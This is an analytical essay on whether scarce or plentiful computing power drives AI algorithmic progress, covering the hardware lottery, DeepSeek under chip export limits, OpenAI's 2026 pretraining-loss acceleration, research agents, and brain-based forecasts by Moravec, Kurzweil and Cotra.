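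In 2019, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew what he called "the bitter lesson" from the same history. He argued that general methods that can use more computation, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his account, researchers keep adding such knowledge because it helps at first, but their programs then stop improving even as computers get cheaper. His examples included chess, where deep search beat programs that relied more on human understanding of the game.

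Hooker and Sutton agree that an idea's success depends heavily on computing power, and that researchers can dismiss a good idea because their machines are too slow. They disagree about whether success shows that an idea is better than its rivals. Sutton's view implies that neural networks won because they make better use of computation, while Hooker's implies that different chips might have produced a different winner.

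Two experiments from the early 2010s give each of them some support. In 2012 Google trained a large network to recognise cats using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards. The first experiment shows that neural networks could succeed on hardware that didn't suit them, as Sutton would expect. But few laboratories could have afforded 16,000 cores, so cheap graphics cards greatly increased the number of people who could work on the idea.

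Sutton's argument is also harder to apply than it sounds, because today's AI chips do the operations in a matrix multiplication very quickly but can be much slower at other kinds. Capsule networks, for example, which keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on graphics cards. Comparing them with ordinary neural networks on those cards therefore measures both how good each method is and how well it suits the chip.

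A fair comparison might require a chip designed for the losing idea, but few people will pay for one. Hooker says a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg ask in Computer Architecture Today whether the hardware lottery has ended now that nearly all AI researchers use similar hardware. This at least lets ideas compete on the same machines, but Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg warn that it may only hide the problem, since researchers won't notice a good idea that needs a different kind of chip. They suggest making AI chips more general and programmable, as graphics cards became before AlexNet.

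Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is weak evidence that faster hardware leads programmers to trade detail for speed. The methods it describes as successful leave out human knowledge, but they use more computation instead of saving it.

### What case histories miss

People choose these cases because the techniques became famous. A fair sample would include ideas that stayed useless after fast hardware arrived, but few people write histories of those. Hindsight also makes early versions easier to find. Once spreadsheets had succeeded, historians could recognise LANPAR as a spreadsheet, and Gassée could remember dreaming of something like VisiCalc.

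The same LessWrong commenter asked what software would still have been missing by 1980 if computers like those of 2010 had appeared in 1970. Nobody can run that experiment, and comparing the histories of physicists and statisticians is only a partial substitute, because the two groups differed in their problems and training as well as in their machines.

The most serious gap in the record is the ideas that nobody has had yet. Suppose a new kind of hardware becomes common and makes many ideas possible, each of which takes an average of 30 years to discover. After 16 years, people will have found only about 41 percent of them. Those will have taken about seven years on average, so a historian who looked only at known techniques would conclude that good ideas come soon after the hardware. The commenter's failure to think of any late ideas is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

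## Whether scarce or plentiful computing produces more shortcuts

Programmers short of computing power have good reason to look for ways to save it. Those with plenty can test more ideas, some of which will also save computation. Comparing laboratories with different supplies of chips, and periods in which the supply changed, can help show which effect is larger.

### More hardware, more ideas to try

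In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware. This puzzled him, because huge companies develop hardware through large coordinated projects, while algorithms mostly come from small groups who watch and copy each other. He suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but people can't explore most of them on the machines they have. In his account, better hardware lets people try more of these ideas, and a few beat the best existing method.

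On 5 June he added that people may already know better algorithms that have too much overhead to work on smaller machines. Software would then improve along with hardware even if nobody had a new idea.

If hardware limits how many ideas people can explore, algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does. The growth in single-processor speed had slowed by 2013, so Hanson predicted that gains would shrink for algorithms that work one step at a time and continue for those that split the work among many processors. He expected gains in the parallel algorithms to shrink too once parallel hardware improved more slowly.

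Linear-programming solvers allow a rough check. On Grötschel's planning benchmark, hardware became about 58 percent faster each year between 1988 and 2003, and algorithms about 104 percent. Koch and colleagues' averages for 2001 to 2020 are about 17 percent a year for hardware and 12 percent for algorithms. Both slowed, as Hanson would expect. But the earlier benchmark probably became famous because its speed-up was so large, which would exaggerate the slowdown. Good new algorithms may also have become harder to find.

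Hanson's explanation applies to every kind of invention. More trials could produce lossy shortcuts, exact speed-ups or methods that use more computation to get better results, and the explanation gives no reason to expect one of these over the others.

### What scarcity makes worth inventing

Directed technical change is the economic idea that inventors work on whatever current prices and supplies make profitable. It suggests that researchers will look for methods that save compute when chips are scarce, and for methods that turn extra compute into better results when chips are plentiful.

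A 10 percent saving on computing is worth $100,000 to a laboratory that spends $1 million a year on it, but $100 million to one that spends $1 billion. The richer laboratory may therefore put more effort into saving compute, even though computing is less scarce there.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use directed technical change to reinterpret the evidence that many algorithms help most at large scale. Economists often describe AI capabilities, C, as the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

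C = A · T

Appendix A of the paper offers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. A better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it.

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capabilities if C = A · T | Capabilities if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
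| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If algorithms and compute both improve tenfold, capabilities rise a hundredfold under either formula, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the historical record. If compute stays at 100, making algorithms ten times better raises capabilities tenfold under the first formula but not at all under the second. Under the second, capabilities can never exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

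Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias towards large scale may be a result of growing compute, so it doesn't necessarily show that algorithms can't make much progress without more chips. Because developers expected bigger machines every year, they looked for algorithms that would do well on them. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers would have had no reason to seek such algorithms and no way to check that they worked. They might instead have found algorithms that made better and better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

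The paper contains a figure that fits this suggestion. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about 1.5-fold a year for small models. The two figures cover different periods and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to find savings at small scale when they compete to find them.

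Measuring the progress of algorithms more often also reduces how much growing compute inflates it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tries the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, the new algorithms seem 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between measurements. Gundlach and colleagues compared algorithms across 11 years, in which compute grew far more, so their results can show a strong effect of scale even if a company that measures its progress every few months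 sees little of it.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so laboratories with similar goals have very different amounts of hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, Horinger is a little over two years behind Colossus 2. Chinese developers are short of chips compared with their American rivals, but not by the standards of a few years ago.

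DeepSeek's papers show some direct effects of the export restrictions. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 chip for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. A common way to train large models splits each layer's calculations across several chips, which must constantly exchange results. DeepSeek avoided this method because of the slow links. Its clearest response to the restrictions was therefore to divide the work differently, without losing any detail.

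DeepSeek-V3 also used far less compute than some American models. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times as much. DeepSeek still reported better results than Llama's in mathematics and coding. Because DeepSeek had few chips, its lower use of compute is consistent with directed technical change.

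But companies with plenty of chips have taken the same shortcuts. Researchers at Google developed the modern mixture of experts, the design that lets DeepSeek-V3 use only a small share of its parameters at a time, and Meta adopted it for Llama 4 in 2025. NVIDIA, which is unlikely to be short of its own chips, ran the largest of the 4-bit training experiments. The restrictions don't directly explain DeepSeek's 8-bit training, because the H800 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, but having fewer chips in total may have made 8-bit training more worth the effort.

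Counting published shortcuts would be misleading, because DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their best models. Those three companies could be using many of the same techniques, or better ones.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may also help explain how well Chinese models perform. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

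If the official is right, comparing test scores with compute makes Chinese algorithms look more efficient than they are, because some of the compute behind those scores was American. But distillation can't explain the savings from sparse attention or from DeepSeek's way of dividing work among H800s, because those methods save compute whatever text a model learns from. Distillation also appeals most to developers who are short of chips, and it needs a larger model to copy, so this shortcut would have depended on both scarce computing in China and plentiful computing in the United States.

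The comparison therefore gives moderate support to the idea that scarcity encourages savings. It gives little support to the idea that plenty discourages them.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's progress in 2026 is a different kind of test, because the company already had a great deal of computing power when its models suddenly began to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this measure leaves out everything a model learns later from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at solving problems and writing code.

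OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

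In *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, Aubard (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. At the earlier pace, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

Part of the change might come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement affected the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that these problems explain the curve.

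A rough calculation shows how much compute the fall might have required. Suppose that loss follows the same kind of formula as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments,

loss − m = k · E^(−0.09)

where m is the lowest possible loss, k is a constant and E is effective compute, the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If E grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall slightly less each year than the year before, so steady growth can't produce a sudden acceleration. Nobody outside OpenAI knows m for its code, but two guesses give a range. Both start from GPT-4's loss of 0.91.

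| Lowest possible loss (m) | Yearly growth in E for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth in E for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 58 times |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that better algorithms have multiplied its effect by about three each year, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. The growth needed in 2026 could be close to that rate, while the growth needed in the earlier period is far below it. The exponent comes from small models trained on ordinary text, so these numbers could be well off, but they suggest that the slow earlier years need explaining as much as 2026 does.

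In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) explains both by proposing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud, the company's model from that time, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements together and use computing power it already had for a few larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another proves better.

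Don't Worry About the Vase gives a similar picture of the slow years. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. If this is right, the history resembles the min(A, T)·T formula. Researchers would have collected better algorithms whose full benefit came only when training runs grew. It would also mean that ample compute in 2026 went into bigger training runs, and that the acceleration doesn't show that OpenAI had found more shortcuts.

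Better data may account for some of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But if the benefits of new algorithms grow with compute, as Gundlach says in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a test on small models will understate the recipes' importance. No public figures show how much compute or what data OpenAI used for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from each.

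### What research agents add

AI agents may also have sped up the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Agents let a company use chips to do research work, so plentiful computing could now produce new algorithms more directly than Hanson described.

METR estimated in a separate report that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the chips needed to test what the agents produce. His calculation uses a model in which

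progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute to keep up, progress becomes twice as fast, but part of the speedup comes from the extra chips. Counting the chips' contribution lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

In a comment added in late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers an explanation that doesn't involve agents. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models had a similar single speed-up in late 2025, so that one may have come from the company adopting the same kind of training later. This argument rests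 on an index of benchmark scores and doesn't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

METR has also directly tested what agents can do with more money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Gundlach values the speedrun as evidence because every record-setting entry is fully documented. Contributors' answers suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including the agents and the chips for their experiments.

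Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the fruit within reach goes quickly and further searching finds little. The curve comes from a single run on a task that human competitors had already optimised heavily, so agents might do better on newer problems. But it is still evidence against the idea that anyone with enough chips can keep finding shortcuts at a steady rate.

The same paper estimates whether AI is improving research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or training compute. On current estimates, that would require each extra point on an index of AI capabilities to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high, but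 even if it is accurate, it comes to only 9 percent a point. They add that the figure seems to be rising.

### Whether experiments need more compute

If agents eventually supply almost unlimited research labour, progress will depend on whether that labour can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula that economists use for production. With equal weight on research compute, K, and labour, L, the speed of progress is

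speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, close to an estimate for American manufacturing, even unlimited labour would make progress only about six times as fast. With ρ at −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and with ρ at zero there is no limit.

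Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and zero for AI research, so a shortage of compute would matter little at first but could matter a lot later. Estimates from manufacturing describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Researchers can stop failing experiments early or run smaller ones, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.

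Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. But the world has been able to run fewer of these over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and that it did not slow.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Small tests have also misled developers about important choices, as with Kaplan's rule for model size and 4-bit training methods.

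Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure ρ in 2025 with data on the compute and staff of leading AI companies. When they counted all research compute alike, labour seemed able to replace compute easily. When they measured compute by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, labour could hardly replace it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

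## Forecasts that used brain simulation to predict AI

Since the 1970s, forecasters have compared computers with the brain to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Each had to decide how much of the brain's detail a program would need to reproduce, so those decisions, as well as the predicted dates, can be checked against later events.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. His calculation went as follows:

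1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

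The second step already takes a shortcut, because Moravec counted the instructions in an efficient edge-finding program instead of the work of modeling the retina's 100 million neurons. His estimate is therefore for a simulation rather than an emulation. His total comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and said the figure was for programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do.

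Even the integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest model in Izhikevich's comparison, takes 5,000 operations a second to simulate, and a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 1.2 million. The recent estimate for a brain of five-compartment neurons with synapses is 14 quintillion operations a second, 140,000 times Moravec's figure.

The third step is the least certain, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation for its size as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. His earliest estimate, in the 1970s, compared switching operations in brains and circuits and gave only 1 trillion.

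Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he gave no separate evidence for the fraction, so the comparison does little to confirm his estimate.

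He also attributed AI's slow progress to slow hardware. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and their programs stayed at about a million instructions a second. His adviser John McCarthy had thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec's history of text recognition supports the abundance claim. When common computers reached 10 million instructions a second, the good programs used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The best vision programs on the slowest machines were hand-crafted to reduce the input as efficiently as possible, while faster machines let programs weigh many more possibilities.

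### Kurzweil's two figures

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second for one brain. The lower figure is for matching what each brain region does. Kurzweil reached it by combining Moravec's retina estimate with similar estimates for hearing and the cerebellum, which gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and then raising the result to be cautious.

The upper figure is for copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. If each can carry a signal every five milliseconds, the brain handles roughly 10¹⁶ signals a second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to model interactions inside the cell, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations a second. His memory estimates differ even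 more, at 10¹³ bits for the brain's functions and 10¹⁸ bits for its individual connections.

Grace (2015) compared several such estimates using the computing prices of the time. The last price below applies her rate to Kurzweil's upper figure.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What the program reproduces | Price per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | The combined output of groups of neurons | $3 |
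| Kurzweil, lower | 10 quadrillion | What each brain region does | $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, upper | 10 quintillion | Neurons, connections and interactions within cells | $1 million |

Grace observed that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so either the figure was too low or the software was missing. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil had called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected brain research to supply the software in time for a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029.

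### If the software comes late

The argument that Shulman and Sandberg examined in 2010, which they took from Moravec and others, puts human-level AI before 2060. Its first premise is that exponential improvement will make brain-scale hardware cheap within several decades, and its second is that the software will probably follow within another two. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the second premise were wrong. *Why early singularities are softer* gives their reasoning:

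1. More hardware makes an AI more effective, because it can run faster or in more copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little capacity left for more copies, so progress will be gradual and depend on further hardware.
3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough. When someone finds the missing ideas, existing machines will be able to run many copies at once, and progress will be sudden.
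4. Human-level AI should therefore bring gradual change if it comes early and sudden change if it comes late.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses its title as the term for the unused capacity in the third step. If computing power doubles every 18 months and the software arrives 15 years after a machine could first run it, a machine of the same price can by then run about 1,000 copies.

Sandberg leaned towards thinking that software was the bottleneck. Hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He added that a hardware overhang could occur with brain emulation if the neuroscience took longer to develop than the computers.

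Modern AI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 could therefore generate about 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. Developers who need their largest computer to train a model can use that computer to run many copies of the model as soon as training ends, even if hardware was the bottleneck.

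### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objected that estimates of the brain's computation are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they don't know the other two. The brain shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and a different design might need much more or much less.

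Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. AI uses electricity very differently from a brain, and he expected it to use computation just as differently.

He was confident that AI could eventually need less computation than a brain. Neurons usually fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel. A fast processor can do that kind of work one step at a time, but slow parts running in parallel can't always do what a fast processor does.

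The essay is an invented conversation in which Moravec predicts AI for around 2010. This is unfair to him, because his actual 1988 forecast was about hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he added that nobody was likely to use such an expensive supercomputer to do what any human could.

Carl Shulman replied online that Moravec's forecasts looked fairly good for such a difficult problem. AI was years behind Moravec's dates, partly because computing prices had fallen more slowly than expected, but a boom had come when computing reached roughly the scale he had identified. Shulman also argued that computing power had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing.

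Another participant objected that a constant number of researchers can still produce steadily better algorithms. The participant also doubted that any reasonable amount of extra computing would let old chess-style search match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Shulman's reply shows that computing is a useful guide to progress, but not that the brain is a good guide to how much computing AI needs, because the boom could have come at that scale for other reasons.

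### Where a later brain-based forecast went wrong

Yudkowsky mainly criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors. She compared the growth of effective compute with several estimates of what human-level AI would need, most of them taken from biology. Her central forecast was the 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Ajeya Cotra's forecast was close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient a year, but they improved about 200 percent a year. Her main evidence was that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 70 percent a year. She lowered that rate because she thought progress on a harder goal would be slower, but it was faster.

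Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed. At the measured rate, a trillionfold increase takes 12 years instead of 22. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives a forecast of 2030. By contrast, keeping only the most plausible estimate, for a human brain that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the forecast.

The largest error was therefore in estimating how quickly people would learn to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters didn't know. But he had also expected new methods to make such calculations useless, and by early 2026 none had. Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress had held up well.

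### What AI researchers said about hardware

AI researchers have been asked in surveys how much hardware mattered. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues ran the first survey in the series, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports on a second round with nearly the same questions. In a larger round in 2023, researchers were asked to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms.

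On average, the respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the differences were modest, and they thought all five factors had contributed substantially, so their answers don't support the view that cheap computing was the dominant cause.

The question also cut the inputs by different amounts. For computing, it halved the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. If costs had really fallen 100-fold, respondents had to imagine a tenfold fall, which would leave a tenth as much computing per dollar. The question only halved researcher effort. That difference alone might explain why hardware came first.

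Respondents also had to guess what would have happened if machines had been slower, including which algorithms people would still have found. Suspiciously many answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped completely, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and their other answers depended heavily on wording. When asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, they said 17 years away on average, but when asked for the chance that it would arrive by certain years, they gave answers that implied 34 years.

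In 2019 Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how unlimited computing would affect AI progress. Most predicted that progress would be at least 50 percent faster. Such surveys are useful records of opinion, but the experiments with old and new programs are better evidence of what hardware contributed.

### Proofs without neurons

By late 2026, AI systems that do not simulate neurons had proved major open conjectures. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's models had settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Moravec had correctly expected computers to master theorem proving before hand-eye coordination.

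These proofs show that a program can do some of the hardest intellectual work without simulating any of the brain's cellular detail. AI therefore does not need a neuron-by-neuron simulation, and Moravec and Kurzweil were right to base their forecasts on what the brain does.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough comparison with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Generating 50 tokens a second takes about 3.7 trillion FLOP per second, far below his estimate for a brain. By the same estimate, training the model took as much computation as a brain does in about 1,000 years. AI uses computation very differently from a brain, as Yudkowsky said. Moravec foresaw part of this difference. He expected supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power to do the training, and manufacturers to copy the results into many robots.

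This leaves open how much detail an emulation of a person would need. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the brain or program that produced it, and any correct proof will do. A copy of a person has to have that person's memories and react as that person would, which is why Kurzweil gave a separate figure 1,000 times higher. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence could need less computation than a brain, but he accepted that uploading a human might require simulating in extra detail how chemical signals flow between neurons. Moravec's edge-finding program could do the job of a typical retina, but it would contain no information about how one person's retina differs from another's.
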